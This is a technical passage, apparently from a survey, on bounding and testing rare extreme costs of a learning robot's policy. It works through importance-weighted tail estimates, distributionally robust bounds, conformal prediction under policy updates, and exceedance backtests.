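Σ w_i · ln g(C_i − u; σ, ξ), summed over the exceedances,

where g is the GPD's density, and it would estimate the exceedance rate ζ as the sum of the same weights divided by n. The effective number of exceedances is then (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i². With 100 exceedances, of which one has a weight of 50 and the others 0.5, this is about 4. The standard error of ξ would be about 0.6, compared with 0.12 for 100 exceedances of equal weight.

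### Bounds on the whole distribution

Chandak and colleagues also turn the weighted estimate into a bound. They choose several cost levels and calculate a confidence interval for the weighted cumulative probability at each. Cumulative probability cannot decrease as cost rises, so these intervals also limit its value between the chosen levels. Together, the intervals form a band that contains the entire distribution with, say, 95% confidence. The worst distribution inside the band gives an upper bound on any quantile or CVaR, and all these bounds hold simultaneously. But if the band allows more than 0.01% of episodes to exceed every cost level below 1,000, the bound on q(0.0001) is the maximum cost of 1,000.

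The guarantee requires known action probabilities and independent episodes, but successive batches from a learning agent are not independent. The old policy must also have given at least a fixed minimum probability to every action the new policy might take.

The experiments used a diabetes simulator, a recommender system and a navigation task. The estimates followed the true distributions closely, but each plotted distribution took about 95,000 samples. Bounds on CVaR and variance needed more data to tighten than bounds on the median. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the data, were much tighter but have no guaranteed coverage.

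Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, give a formula with explicit constants for problems with a single decision. With probability 1 − δ, the error in the estimated distribution is nowhere larger than

4·w_max·ln(4/δ)/n + 2·√( 2·E[w²]·ln(4/δ)/n ),

where w_max is the largest possible weight. Suppose the policy doesn't change at all, so that every weight is 1. At 95% confidence, reducing this error to 0.0001 still takes about 3.5 billion samples. Counting needs only about 30,000 episodes without a violation to support the operator's claim. The formula demands so much more because it allows the same absolute error in the far tail as in the middle of the distribution. A change of policy multiplies the requirement by roughly E[w²].

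For costs between 0 and a maximum B, the error in CVaR(p) is at most B/p times the error in the distribution. With B = 1,000 and p = 0.0001, a distribution error of 0.0001 allows a CVaR error of 1,000, the entire range. The error in a quantile has no limit proportional to the distribution error. If incidents cost 400 and nothing else costs more than 50, an increase in incidents from 0.009% to 0.011% of episodes raises q(0.0001) from at most 50 to 400.

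The 2022 paper extends the analysis to episodes with many steps. Huang and colleagues prove that, for large samples, every estimator has a worst-case error of at least a constant times √(E[w²]/n). A better estimator alone therefore cannot remove the problem of the growing second moment.

A better estimator can still help in some cases. P(C > 150) can be estimated directly, or by estimating P(C ≤ 150) and subtracting it from 1. The two results are identical with ordinary sample frequencies but differ with importance weights. Suppose E[w²] = 2, the weights are unrelated to cost, and 0.01% of the 16,000 episodes exceed 150. The direct estimate has a standard error of about 0.0001, while the indirect one has a standard error of about 0.008 because it includes the weights of all the episodes at or below 150. Huang and colleagues found that the direct version was far better for CVaR in a simulated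 walk along a cliff edge.

They also developed a doubly robust estimator, which uses the weighted data to correct a learned model of the environment. This estimator beat pure importance weighting on the cliff task and in a diabetes simulator. On the cliff task, the model alone estimated the low-cost tail well but the high-cost tail poorly. Even a perfect model doesn't remove all the variance, because the corrections still multiply the environment's randomness by the weights.

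The test conditions favoured reweighting. Episodes had 200 steps, and the old policy mixed the new policy with random actions, so it covered everything the new policy could do. The reported CVaR averaged the worst quarter of outcomes.

*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) estimates each candidate policy's outcome distribution with importance weights, then selects a policy using a conservative assessment of its risk. It also concerns single decisions, where the weight is one ratio instead of a product of 1,000. All of these methods estimate observed outcomes rather than a cost critic's predictions. EVO combines old data with a learned cost critic, but it uses the rescaling that distorts quantiles.

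### Letting the tail drift

Reweighting corrects for a known change of policy. A different approach is to treat the change as a trend and fit it. The simplest version lets the scale of the GPD vary with time:

ln σ(t) = a + b·t, with ξ constant.

The logarithm keeps σ positive. The exceedance rate ζ can have its own trend, and a measured condition, such as the number of people in the warehouse, can replace t.

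Suppose the policy stays fixed but the warehouse gets steadily busier, so that σ rises from 8 to 10 over 2,000 episodes while ζ = 0.05 and ξ = 0.2. A GPD with a constant scale of about 9 gives q(0.0001) ≈ 136. The drifting model gives 148 at the end of the period and forecasts 163 after another 1,000 episodes, which would give the operator advance warning that the quantile is about to exceed the limit of 150.

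But estimating the trend takes more data than this. The total change in ln σ is 0.22, and with 100 exceedances spread evenly over the period, the standard error of its estimate is 0.41. The data would be compatible with anything from σ nearly halving to σ almost tripling. A trend in ξ would be even harder to estimate and would have a larger effect on the extrapolation.

Streaming versions of peaks over threshold, which engineers use to detect anomalies in sensor data, update the GPD as each new exceedance arrives. Drift is commonly handled by subtracting a moving average of recent values and fitting the tail to the differences. This works if the whole distribution moves up or down together. The corner-cutting policy has a lower average cost and a higher extreme quantile, so the moving average would shift the estimated tail in the wrong direction. Some anomaly detectors also leave flagged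 values out of later fits so that a fault doesn't raise the alarm threshold, but doing this for a safety bound would discard the most important observations.

Chandak and colleagues give a version without a GPD. They assume that the probability of staying below any given value follows a smooth curve over past and future episodes, fit that curve by regression and forecast it. They tested this on a recommender system in which users' interest in five items changed over 1,000 episodes, using data from a random policy to bound the results of a near-optimal policy in the next episode. Bounds that ignored drift failed when interests changed quickly. Allowing for drift made the bounds more accurate but wider, and their coverage is only approximate.

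Users' interests in this test changed regardless of the predicted bounds, but a learning agent responds to its own tail estimate. Suppose estimated tail costs have fallen for 50 updates because the training penalty was high. A trend model forecasts a further fall, and the algorithm relaxes the penalty in response, which makes tail costs rise and the forecast wrong.

Choosing which policy to deploy adds a bias that no trend can represent. Prinster and colleagues note that if an agent deploys the most aggressive candidate policy that looks safe, it will favour candidates whose risk it has underestimated, just as it favours actions whose costs it has underestimated. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true q(0.0001) of 160, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 36. The lowest estimate averages about 93, which is well below the limit, even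 though every candidate's true value is above it.

Measured conditions that the policy cannot influence, such as the number of people on a shift, are more useful than time. The number of people near the robot is less suitable because the robot's route affects it. A model could also relate σ to features of the policy, such as average speed, but this would be unreliable for a policy that behaves in a new way.

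Some learned critics already use part of this idea. EVAC makes σ and ξ functions of the state and action, so its estimated tail varies with them. EVO refits its GPD in every round, which follows changes after they happen but doesn't forecast them. Neither method models a trend in the tail parameters over training.

### Taking the worst case near the fitted tail

Instead of predicting how the tail will change, the operator could allow for every change up to a certain size. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, calculate

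the largest value of P(C > x) over all distributions P with D(P, P_fit) ≤ δ,

where P_fit is the fitted extreme value model, D measures how different two distributions are, and δ is the radius of the neighbourhood. They designed the method for errors in the model. They cite a warning that the usual measures of uncertainty in extreme value analysis should count as lower bounds, because they leave out the possibility that the model is wrong. In one of their examples, the standard method severely underestimated an extreme quantile, while the robust version covered it.

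The choice of D largely determines whether the answer is useful. KL divergence is the most popular choice, but Blanchet and Murthy prove that every KL neighbourhood, however small, contains a distribution whose tail is at least

P(C > x) ≥ c / ( ln P_fit(C > x) )²

for some constant c and all sufficiently large x. If the fitted tail falls like a power of x, this one falls only like 1/(ln x)². The worst-case CVaR can then be infinite if cost has no upper limit. This is the same weakness that lets a small policy update make a rare event far more common.

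Rényi divergences of order α > 1 restrict large increases more strongly. For order 2, the radius limits E[w²], the same second moment that determines the variance of importance weighting, with w now the ratio of the two cost distributions. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

P(C > x) = E_fit[ w · 1{C > x} ] ≤ √( E_fit[w²] ) · √( P_fit(C > x) ).

The worst-case tail falls like the square root of the fitted one, which doubles ξ. For a general order α and a positive ξ, Blanchet and Murthy find a worst-case shape of

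ξ* = ξ · α/(α − 1).

A fitted ξ of 0.2 becomes 0.4 at α = 2 and 0.6 at α = 1.5. At α = 1.25 it reaches 1, where CVaR is infinite. As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence approaches KL and ξ* grows without limit.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, show that for heavy-tailed models the worst case behaves like

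P(C > x) ≈ δ / x^s for large x,

where s is a number the analyst picks when defining the distance. The heaviness of the worst-case tail therefore depends on s and not on the fitted ξ. With s = 1, data with ξ = 0.1 and data with ξ = 0.4 lead to the same limiting tail. Worst cases based on KL and related divergences depend more on the fitted tail.

For the warehouse robot's original fit, with σ = 8, ξ = 0.2 and ζ = 0.05, these choices give very different worst-case quantiles:

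| Neighbourhood | Worst-case q(0.0001) |
|---|---|
| None (the fitted curve) | 124 |
| Wasserstein distance with s = 1, at most 0.01 | 256 |
| Second moment E[w²], at most 1.01 | 335 |
| KL divergence, at most 0.01 | about 80 billion |

The radii are on different scales, so the table can't be used to rank the measures. The KL result far exceeds the robot's maximum cost of 1,000, so that maximum is the only useful bound. Keeping the worst-case quantile at 150 would require a KL radius below about 0.00003.

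Birghila and colleagues apply their bounds to Danish fire insurance claims, and neither they nor Blanchet and Murthy study learned cost critics. An engineer could calculate the same worst case around a generalized Pareto distribution fitted to a critic's predictions, but the radius would have to cover the critic's error as well as the change of policy.

Choosing the radius is difficult even without a critic. In the Wasserstein case with s = 1, the robot's worst-case quantile reaches 1,000 once the radius exceeds about 0.08. The corner-cutting policy is at least 0.2 away from the old one, because their mean costs differ by at least that much. Any radius large enough to include it therefore gives no information about q(0.0001).

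Deriving the radius from a limit on the policy update doesn't solve the problem either. If the squared action ratio averages 1.01 per step, the second moment for a whole episode can reach 21,000. The fitted curve gives a probability of about 0.004% that cost exceeds 150, but with that second moment, the probability could be as high as 94% in the worst case.

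## Which guarantees carry over from one policy to the next?

Conformal prediction turns a cost critic's past errors into a bound on the cost of the next episode, without assuming a particular shape for the cost distribution. But it assumes that the next episode comes from the same distribution as the past ones, and a policy update breaks this assumption. Two recent methods carry a conformal guarantee across an update, one by widening the bound and the other by limiting the update. Their experiments used risk levels at least a thousand times higher than the warehouse operator's.

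### From past errors to a bound

Suppose the operator fixes the robot's policy and critic, then runs n calibration episodes that play no part in training. The standard procedure, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Record the critic's prediction Q at the start of each episode and the total undiscounted cost C at the end.
2. Calculate each error, S = C − Q.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one with rank k = (n + 1)(1 − p), rounded up.
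4. Add this error to the critic's prediction for a new episode.

With n = 99 and p = 0.05, k is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 40 and the critic predicts a cost of 30 for the next episode, the bound is 70. In general,

P(C_new ≤ Q_new + S_(k)) ≥ 1 − p.

The proof uses only the new error's rank when it is pooled with the 99 old ones. If every ordering of the 100 errors is equally likely, the new error has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case it cannot exceed the 95th smallest old error. Statisticians call errors exchangeable when every ordering is equally likely. Errors from independent episodes are exchangeable if the policy and conditions stay the same.

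The critic doesn't have to be accurate. If it predicts discounted cost or misses rare harm, those faults appear in the errors and widen the bound. But the guarantee averages over situations, so the bound can still be valid at p = 0.0001 even if one episode in 20,000 begins with a sensor fault that always breaks it.

### The sample floor

The rank k cannot exceed the number of errors, so a finite bound requires

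n ≥ 1/p − 1.

At p = 0.0001, this means at least 9,999 calibration episodes. With fewer, the error that step 3 selects doesn't exist, and the bound is infinite by convention. For the warehouse robot, whose maximum cost is 1,000, the bound would then be 1,000. The operator's earlier sample of 2,000 episodes cannot give a finite bound at any tail level below about 0.0005.

With exactly 9,999 episodes, the bound depends on the single largest error. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, point out that the guarantee also averages over calibration sets, and that the coverage from any one set follows a beta distribution. Under that distribution, the operator's bound has a 37% chance of failing more often than once in 10,000 episodes, and a 5% chance of failing more often than three times in 10,000. To be 95% confident that a bound based on the largest error fails no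 more than once in 10,000 episodes, the operator needs about 30,000 episodes, as many as the counting method needed. The advantage over counting is that the bound can vary with the starting situation.

### How much coverage a shift can remove

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. "The cost exceeds the bound" is one such event, so after a policy update

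P_new(C > bound) ≤ p + TV.

At p = 0.1, a total variation (TV) shift of 0.01 raises the permitted failure rate from 10% to 11%, which hardly matters. At p = 0.0001, the same shift raises it from 0.01% to 1.01%, about 100 times the operator's limit. Calibrating at a stricter level helps only if TV is below 0.0001. With a TV of 0.00005, for example, the operator could calibrate at p = 0.00005, which requires at least 19,999 episodes. The usual trust regions do not keep TV this small.

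TV also counts changes that lower costs. The corner-cutting policy reduces the share of episodes that cost more than 25 from 5% to about 1%, so its TV from the old policy is at least 0.039. This lowers the guaranteed coverage to about 96% at best, even though the new policy exceeds 150 far less often than that guarantee allows.

### Enlarging the safety radius

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues avoid total variation distance by bounding how far an outcome can move when the policy changes. In their example of a car and a pedestrian, an episode's score is the greatest distance between the pedestrian's actual and predicted positions. The planner chooses a radius r and keeps the car at least r plus a minimum separation from the pedestrian's predicted path.

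The algorithm starts with a radius that the user knows to be safe, usually a very large one, and then repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy n times and record the scores.
2. Find the score q at tail level p − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). This level is stricter than p, so that q is large enough with confidence 1 − δ.
3. Choose a new radius that satisfies r_new ≥ q + L · (largest change in any control input).
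4. Plan a new policy with this radius and deploy it.

L is a sensitivity constant that limits how far the pedestrian's path can move when the car's controls change. Step 3 is circular, because the new controls depend on the new radius. One version of the algorithm searches for a suitable radius and makes a trial plan for each candidate. A cheaper version assumes a limit on how much the planned controls change per unit of radius. Multiplying this limit by L gives a number κ, and if κ is below 1, the smallest safe choice is

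r_new = (q + κ·r)/(1 + κ) if q ≤ r, and r_new = (q − κ·r)/(1 − κ) if q > r.

With r = 2, q = 1 and κ = 0.5, the new radius is 1.33. The algorithm keeps part of the old margin because the pedestrian may react to the new route.

If the planner finds a route that satisfies its constraints, then with confidence 1 − δ the new policy violates the safety condition with probability at most p. This guarantee holds before the policy has run, which recalibration alone cannot achieve. The confidence applies to each update separately, so with δ = 0.05, the guaranteed probability that 20 successive radii are all valid is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

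The sensitivity constant is the main obstacle to using this method on the warehouse robot. Its formula contains the sum 1 + m + m² + … + m^(T−1), where m is the largest factor by which one step can multiply an existing difference in the pedestrian's position. With m = 1.01, the sum is 64 for 50 steps and about 2.1 million for 1,000 steps. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can be overly conservative even for moderate episode lengths. They suggest estimating the constant from the effects of different radii, which adds another chance of error.

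The theory also assumes that people react smoothly to the controls. At the blind corner, a few centimetres may decide whether the robot gets stuck beside a group. A constant large enough to cover that jump would make the radius useless, and an estimate of the constant from policies that never cut the corner would miss the jump. The theory also treats a policy as a fixed sequence of controls, but the warehouse robot's network reacts to its observations.

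### Results with cars and quadcopters

Both experiments used p = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. In the first, a simulated pedestrian moved away from the car, but the prediction model did not account for this reaction. Each policy ran 1,000 times per round, with 50 time steps per run. Both versions of the algorithm reduced the radius to about 0.78 and lowered the route's cost. The pedestrian stayed within the radius at the target rate of 90%.

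A simpler rule recalibrated every round but left out the term for the policy change. Its coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered only when the radius settled. Two rules that never recalibrated ended with radii of about 0.54 and coverage near zero. So policy changes can break an ordinary conformal guarantee even at p = 0.1.

In the second experiment, one quadcopter flew among five others, using a learned policy and a filter that altered unsafe actions. Over five rounds of 200 runs each, the radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre, and reward rose from 1.6 to 2.68. Coverage stayed above 90% and no quadcopters collided, but none collided under the simpler rules either. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions, so the shift between policies was small.

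This experiment also departed from parts of the theory. It set κ to 0.6, but the proof that the radius converges requires κ below 1/3. The safety guarantee does not have this requirement. The algorithm calibrated a radius for each of the five neighbours and used the largest. This covers each neighbour's path with 90% probability, but guarantees only a 50% probability of covering all five at once.

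The correction in step 2 would need a different formula at lower risk levels. At p = 0.0001, the corrected tail level becomes positive only after about 150 million runs. An exact binomial calculation would reduce this to about 30,000, so this obstacle is easier to remove than the sensitivity constant.

### Limiting the departure from a safe policy

Prinster and colleagues adjust the new policy instead of the bound. Conformal Policy Control requires a reference policy whose risk the user knows to be acceptable, and it can start from any optimised policy. It combines them into

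π_β(a|s) ∝ min( π_opt(a|s), β · π_safe(a|s) ).

Raising β moves the combined policy from nearly the safe policy to nearly the optimised one. Suppose the safe policy takes a shortcut with probability 0.01, the optimised policy takes it with probability 0.60, and β = 5. The formula caps the shortcut's probability at 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 and leaves the other route's at 0.40. After rescaling so that the two sum to 1, the combined policy takes the shortcut about 11% of the time.

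To choose β, the algorithm uses recorded actions from the safe policy and any later ones. It gives each action the importance weight w_i = π_β(a_i)/π_past(a_i), where π_past is a mixture of the policies that produced the data. The estimated risk is

( Σ w_i·ℓ_i + w_max·B ) / ( Σ w_i + w_max ).

Here ℓ_i is the observed loss, B the largest possible loss, and w_max the largest weight that the next action could have. The term w_max·B treats the next action as the worst possible one. The algorithm starts with the smallest β and increases it until the estimated risk exceeds p, then keeps the last acceptable value. Its guarantee allows for the bias that comes from selecting a policy by its estimated risk:

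expected loss ≤ p + max(p, B − p) · ε,

where ε is the average relative change in β when one data point is replaced by another.

The operator could set the loss to 1 when an episode's cost exceeds 150 and 0 otherwise, so that expected loss equals the exceedance probability. With a limit of p = 0.0001, ε would have to be below about 0.0001 to keep that probability within twice the limit. A minimum sample size applies here too, because with equal weights the worst-case term alone is 1/(n + 1). The algorithm therefore needs at least 9,999 data points, and more if w_max is above the average weight.

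The theorem assumes exact weights, which require a sum over all possible orderings of the data. The practical algorithm replaces them with the mixture formula above and estimates w_max from samples, so the theorem does not strictly cover it.

### What a cap does for rare events

A cap on the probability ratio restricts rare events more tightly than a limit on average KL divergence does. If the cap applied to whole episodes, no event could become more than β/ψ times as likely as under the safe policy, where ψ is the total probability before rescaling. In the shortcut example, this factor is 5/0.45, or about 11. If the safe policy exceeds 150 once in 200,000 episodes, the new policy would exceed it at most about once in 18,000. This bound follows from the formula and requires no calibration. A new danger like the blind corner also stays rare if the safe policy almost never goes there.

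But a robot cannot easily apply such a cap. Prinster and colleagues sample from the combined policy by drawing proposals and rejecting some, which works for a molecule or a sentence that nobody has used yet. A robot can't reject an episode after people have experienced it. It could cap the ratio at each step instead, but the ratios multiply, so even a tight cap per step becomes very loose over 1,000 steps. The operator would also need about 600,000 episodes without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the safe policy's violation rate is at most one in 200,000.

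### Experiments with Conformal Policy Control

Prinster and colleagues tested policy control on three kinds of task. In the first, a learner chose records from datasets on robot arms, aircraft wing noise and healthcare use to add to its training data. Some records violated an artificial constraint. Policy control kept the violation rate at its target of 0.2 while prediction error fell, sometimes to a lower level than without control.

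The second task was to find the highest point of a two-dimensional function without entering forbidden regions. The controlled version stayed well below the target rate of 0.4. The uncontrolled version exceeded it at all three randomness settings, and its reward was similar or slightly lower.

The third task resembled designing biological molecules. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, many of which were infeasible. Without control, the infeasible share soon rose above 80%. Risk limits above 0.6 made the search more stable and slightly more successful, probably because it wasted fewer evaluations.

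A violation in these tasks wastes one evaluation. The results are good evidence that the algorithm can regulate common failures without reducing performance. They provide no direct evidence about failures that are rare in the calibration data.

### Adaptive conformal inference controls a long-run average

Another approach corrects the bound after each outcome. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference in 2021. It adjusts the working tail level by the rule

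p_next = p_now + η · (p − miss),

where miss is 1 if the cost exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size. A miss makes the next bound more cautious, and each success relaxes it slightly. The long-run share of misses approaches p even if the distribution keeps changing, so the method needs no assumption about how a policy update alters costs.

The guarantee covers only the average over time, not any particular moment. A rule would have the correct average miss rate if it gave the maximum cost of 1,000 as its bound in 9,999 episodes and a bound certain to fail in the next. All the misses could also occur just after policy updates. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues reject this approach for their planner partly because its guarantees are averages over time.

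The rule also works poorly at very low tail levels. With η = 0.005 and p = 0.0001, one miss lowers the working level from 0.0001 to about −0.0049, where the bound is infinite. Each success raises the level by only 0.0000005, so the robot would need about 9,800 episodes without a miss to make it positive again. Gibbs and Candès's formula guarantees an average miss rate within 0.0001 of the target only after about two million episodes. The method also adjusts to a new danger only after the harm has occurred.

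### Conformal prediction with an extrapolated tail

Pasche and colleagues obtain bounds at tail levels below the sample floor by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the highest calibration errors and using an upper confidence limit instead of a point estimate. For a bound at tail level p, they estimate the quantile that errors exceed with probability p/2 and choose a limit that has at most a p/2 chance of falling below the true quantile. A new error can exceed the limit only if the limit is below the true quantile or the error is above it, so the probability of exceeding the limit is at most p.

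This is very cautious at p = 0.0001. If the operator applies the method to the robot's total costs, with no critic, and uses the earlier fit with 100 exceedances, the estimated quantile at p/2 is 144, just below the limit of 150. Its 99.995% upper confidence limit is above 1,000, so 2,000 episodes still give no useful bound.

Pasche and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration points and tail levels from 0.001 to 0.00001. Ordinary conformal bounds were infinite in most settings. Point estimates from the fitted curve failed too often when samples were small and tail levels extreme. The recommended version, which uses profile likelihood, reached its target in almost every setting, though it fell slightly short in one at p = 0.00001. It was often wider than necessary at milder levels. With 1,000 points, the numerical search for the upper limit failed in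 up to 85% of repetitions at the most extreme level, but it never failed with 10,000 points.

They also forecast the daily flow of the river Aare in Bern, using ten years of data for calibration and 38 for testing. At every tail level down to 0.0001, the flow exceeded the bounds no more often than the target allowed. The test was weak at 0.0001 because the expected number of exceedances over the whole test period was only 1.4. A method that failed twice as often as intended would still pass almost a quarter of the time.

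In their forecasts, Pasche and colleagues gave more weight to calibration days from the same season, which handles a shift that repeats every year. They excluded data after 1999 because of a major change in the distribution. They caution that other solutions may be necessary when the relation between the inputs and the outcome drifts. A policy update can change that relation for a cost critic. The method also has no finite-sample guarantee, which they note is impossible beyond the range of the data without further assumptions.

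### The risk levels tested so far

| Method and task | Target risk | Multiple of the operator's 0.0001 | Did the policy change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged radius: car and quadcopters | 0.1 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Conformal Policy Control: choosing data | 0.2 | 2,000 | Yes |
| Conformal Policy Control: function search | 0.4 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Conformal Policy Control: sequence design | Above 0.6 for the best results | Over 6,000 | Yes |
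| Extreme conformal prediction: simulations | 0.001 to 0.00001 | 10 to 0.1 | No |
| Extreme conformal prediction: river flow | Down to 0.0001 | 1 at the lowest level | No |

Only extreme conformal prediction reached the operator's level, and its tests involved no agent whose actions could alter the outcome. The quadcopter experiment is closest to the warehouse robot's case because it combined a learned policy with neighbours that could react. Each round was followed by 100 additional runs as a check, but even 100 runs without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate of 3%.

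## How can a claimed bound be tested against outcomes?

The most direct test of a tail bound is to run the policy and count how often its cost exceeds the bound. This requires no tail model, and a short formula gives the number of episodes needed. For the warehouse robot, the test needs about 30,000 episodes, or 30 million time steps. Tetteh and Fleming trained most of their policies for one million steps, so testing the operator's requirement would take about 30 times as much simulation as training one of those policies.

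### Counting exceedances

The test has five steps:

1. Freeze the policy. This covers the network's weights, any running averages that rescale its inputs, and the choice between random and average actions.
2. Write down the bound, the tail level, the number of episodes n and the highest number of exceedances that still counts as a pass.
3. Run n fresh episodes under the conditions of use and record the total undiscounted cost of each.
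4. Count the exceedances, K.
5. Calculate the highest exceedance probability that is compatible with the count.

At 95% confidence, the limit in step 5 is the value p_max for which

P(at most K exceedances in n episodes, each with probability p_max) = 0.05.

Let p_max be the upper end of an exact binomial confidence interval for the rate at which outcomes exceed the claimed bound. If none of n episodes exceeds the bound, p_max satisfies (1 − p_max)^n = 0.05. Setting p_max to the operator's limit of 0.0001 gives n = 29,956. With only 100 episodes and no exceedances, p_max is about 0.03, almost 300 times that limit.

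Even a small test can provide strong evidence against a bound. If the robot exceeded 150 in one of 20 episodes, the operator would have good reason to think it didn't meet the requirement, because a robot that did would produce this result at most 0.2% of the time.

A rule that allows no exceedances also rejects many good robots. Allowing a few makes the test fairer but longer:

| Exceedances allowed | Episodes needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 100,000 |
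|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
| 3 | about 77,500 | 46% | 99% |
| 10 | about 169,600 | 77% | over 99% |

The operator has to choose a row before the test begins. If the operator plans for 29,956 episodes but would extend the test to 47,400 after one exceedance, a robot whose true rate of exceeding 150 is 1 in 10,000 episodes has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

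Even a 5% probability δ₀ that the test misleads may be too high. Ahn and colleagues point out that a cautious analyst would assume the worst whenever the test misleads, so the cautious estimate of the exceedance probability is roughly δ₀ + p. With δ₀ = 0.05 and p = 0.0001, nearly all of that estimate comes from the test's unreliability. Ahn and colleagues recommend making δ₀ about as small as p. The required sample size grows only with log(1/δ₀), so the robot would need about 92,100 clean episodes, roughly three times as many as before.

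### What a fresh sample can check about a fitted tail

An operator with only 2,000 fresh episodes can still test part of the fitted generalized Pareto distribution (GPD). The earlier fit, with σ = 8 and ξ = 0.2 above a threshold of 25, predicts how many episodes should exceed any higher cost. The last column gives the chance that the test would miss a true rate twice as high as predicted:

| Cost | Predicted exceedances in 2,000 episodes | Counts consistent with the prediction | Chance of missing a doubled rate |
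|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 12 to 29 | 4% |
| 72 | 2 | 0 to 5 | 79% |
| 124 | 0.2 | 0 or 1 | 94% |

The sample tests the curve well at p = 0.01 and hardly at all at p = 0.0001. Beyond the tested range, the bound depends on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape.

Engineers often check that assumption by plotting the observed excesses against the values the GPD predicts. A bend in the middle of the plot is useful evidence of a poor fit. The highest points are much less informative, because even if the robot's curve were exactly right, the largest of 100 exceedances could easily be a cost of 63 or 195.

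Refitting at a higher threshold can also reveal a problem, but agreement between the fits is weaker evidence than it looks because the second fit uses no new data. About 33 of the robot's 100 costs above 25 would also exceed 35, and a fit at 35 would use only those 33.

A stronger check is to fit the tail on a small sample and predict the extremes of a much larger one. In a simulator, the operator could run one million episodes of a frozen policy, divide them into 500 batches of 2,000 and calculate a 95% upper bound on q(0.0001) from each batch. The 100 highest costs in the full million give a good estimate of the true quantile. If the method works, 475 of the 500 bounds, give or take ten, should lie above that estimate.

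This tests the bounding method rather than one bound. Repeating the test for several different policies would show whether the method works across the kinds of behaviour that training produces. The results would still give little assurance about a policy with a new kind of failure, such as cutting the blind corner.

### Backtests from finance

A bank states a value at risk for the next day's trading loss, often at p = 0.01, and later backtests it by comparing it with the actual loss. The bank's positions change, so each day has its own bound, much as each policy update calls for a new bound on the robot's cost. A learning agent could likewise record whether each episode's cost exceeded the bound stated for the policy that ran it. The record would test the procedure that produces the bounds, not the latest bound.

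The economist Paul Kupiec published a standard test of exceedance counts in 1995. With p̂ = K/n, it calculates

LR = 2 · [ K · ln(p̂/p) + (n − K) · ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − p)) ]

and rejects the bounds at the 5% level if LR is above 3.84. Over 250 trading days at p = 0.01, a bank should have 2.5 exceedances on average, and the test rejects its bounds if there are seven or more. It also rejects them if there are none, because the bank then appears to overstate its risk. A safety test has no reason to penalise that.

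The null hypothesis in Kupiec's test is that the bound is correct, so the test can easily miss a false bound when the sample is small. With 2,000 episodes and p = 0.0001, the robot passes if it has at most one exceedance. A robot that exceeds 150 ten times as often as claimed would pass 41% of the time. The null hypothesis in the frozen-policy test is instead that the robot violates its requirement, which suits a safety claim better.

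Exceedances can also cluster even when their total number is right. Suppose a learning agent's bounds are set at p = 0.05 and its policy is updated every 200 episodes. The bounds fail in 20% of the first 50 episodes after each update and never in the remaining 150. The overall rate is 5%, so the bounds pass Kupiec's test. Peter Christoffersen's 1998 test compares the chance of an exceedance just after another exceedance with the chance after an episode without one. Here those chances are about 20% and 4%, so the exceedances are clustered.

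Clustering matters for a frozen policy too, because episodes from the same shift share conditions. If 30,000 clean episodes come from 100 shifts, a dangerous condition that affects one shift in 50 has a 13% chance of being absent from all 100.

Counting exceedances cannot test a claim about CVaR, because it ignores how large they are. Carlo Acerbi and Balazs Szekely proposed several tests for this purpose in 2014. One of them uses

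Z = (sum of all costs above q(p)) / (n · p · CVaR(p)) − 1,

which averages zero when the stated quantile and CVaR are both correct. In 100,000 episodes, the robot's fitted curve, with its CVaR(0.0001) of 158, predicts ten exceedances with a total cost of 1,580. If ten exceedances had a total cost of 3,000, Z would be 0.90. To find out whether chance could explain that, the tester simulates many samples from the claimed distribution, so the verdict depends partly on the tail model.

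Because the warehouse robot's cost has a known maximum, CVaR can be tested without a tail model. CVaR(p) is the minimum of ν + (1/p) · E[max(C − ν, 0)] over all levels ν, so any level chosen in advance gives an upper bound. With ν = 150, a cost above ν exceeds it by at most 850. To show that CVaR(0.0001) is at most 200, the operator would need about 509,000 episodes with no cost above 150, which is 17 times as many as the quantile claim requires. International bank rules reflect the same difficulty. Since the 2016 reforms, they have based capital requirements on CVaR at p = 0.025, but they still require backtests that count exceedances of value at risk.

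### Watching the results arrive

An operator who checks the count after every episode will be tempted to stop at a favourable moment. Sequential tests allow for this. Abraham Wald developed the classic version in the 1940s, which compares how well two exceedance rates explain the record so far. For the robot, the two rates could be the permitted 0.0001 and a safer 0.00001:

M = (0.00001/0.0001)^K · (0.99999/0.9999)^(n − K).

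M starts at 1. Each clean episode multiplies it by about 1.00009, and each exceedance divides it by 10. If the true exceedance rate is 0.0001 or higher, M does not grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The operator can therefore check M as often as they like and, as soon as it reaches 20, accept with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.0001.

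This takes about 33,300 episodes if there are no exceedances, only 11% more than the fixed test. Each exceedance adds about 25,600 episodes. However, a robot with a true rate of 0.00005 meets the requirement, but its M tends to shrink and may never reach 20. Comparing 0.0001 with a safer rate of 0.00005 would give such a robot a much better chance of passing, but would take about 59,900 episodes even with no exceedances.

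The same calculation can stop a test early if the exceedance rate is too high. To show that the rate is above 0.0001, the operator compares 0.0001 with a rate of 0.001 and multiplies the likelihood ratio by 10 at each exceedance. Two exceedances in about the first 1,790 episodes would be enough.

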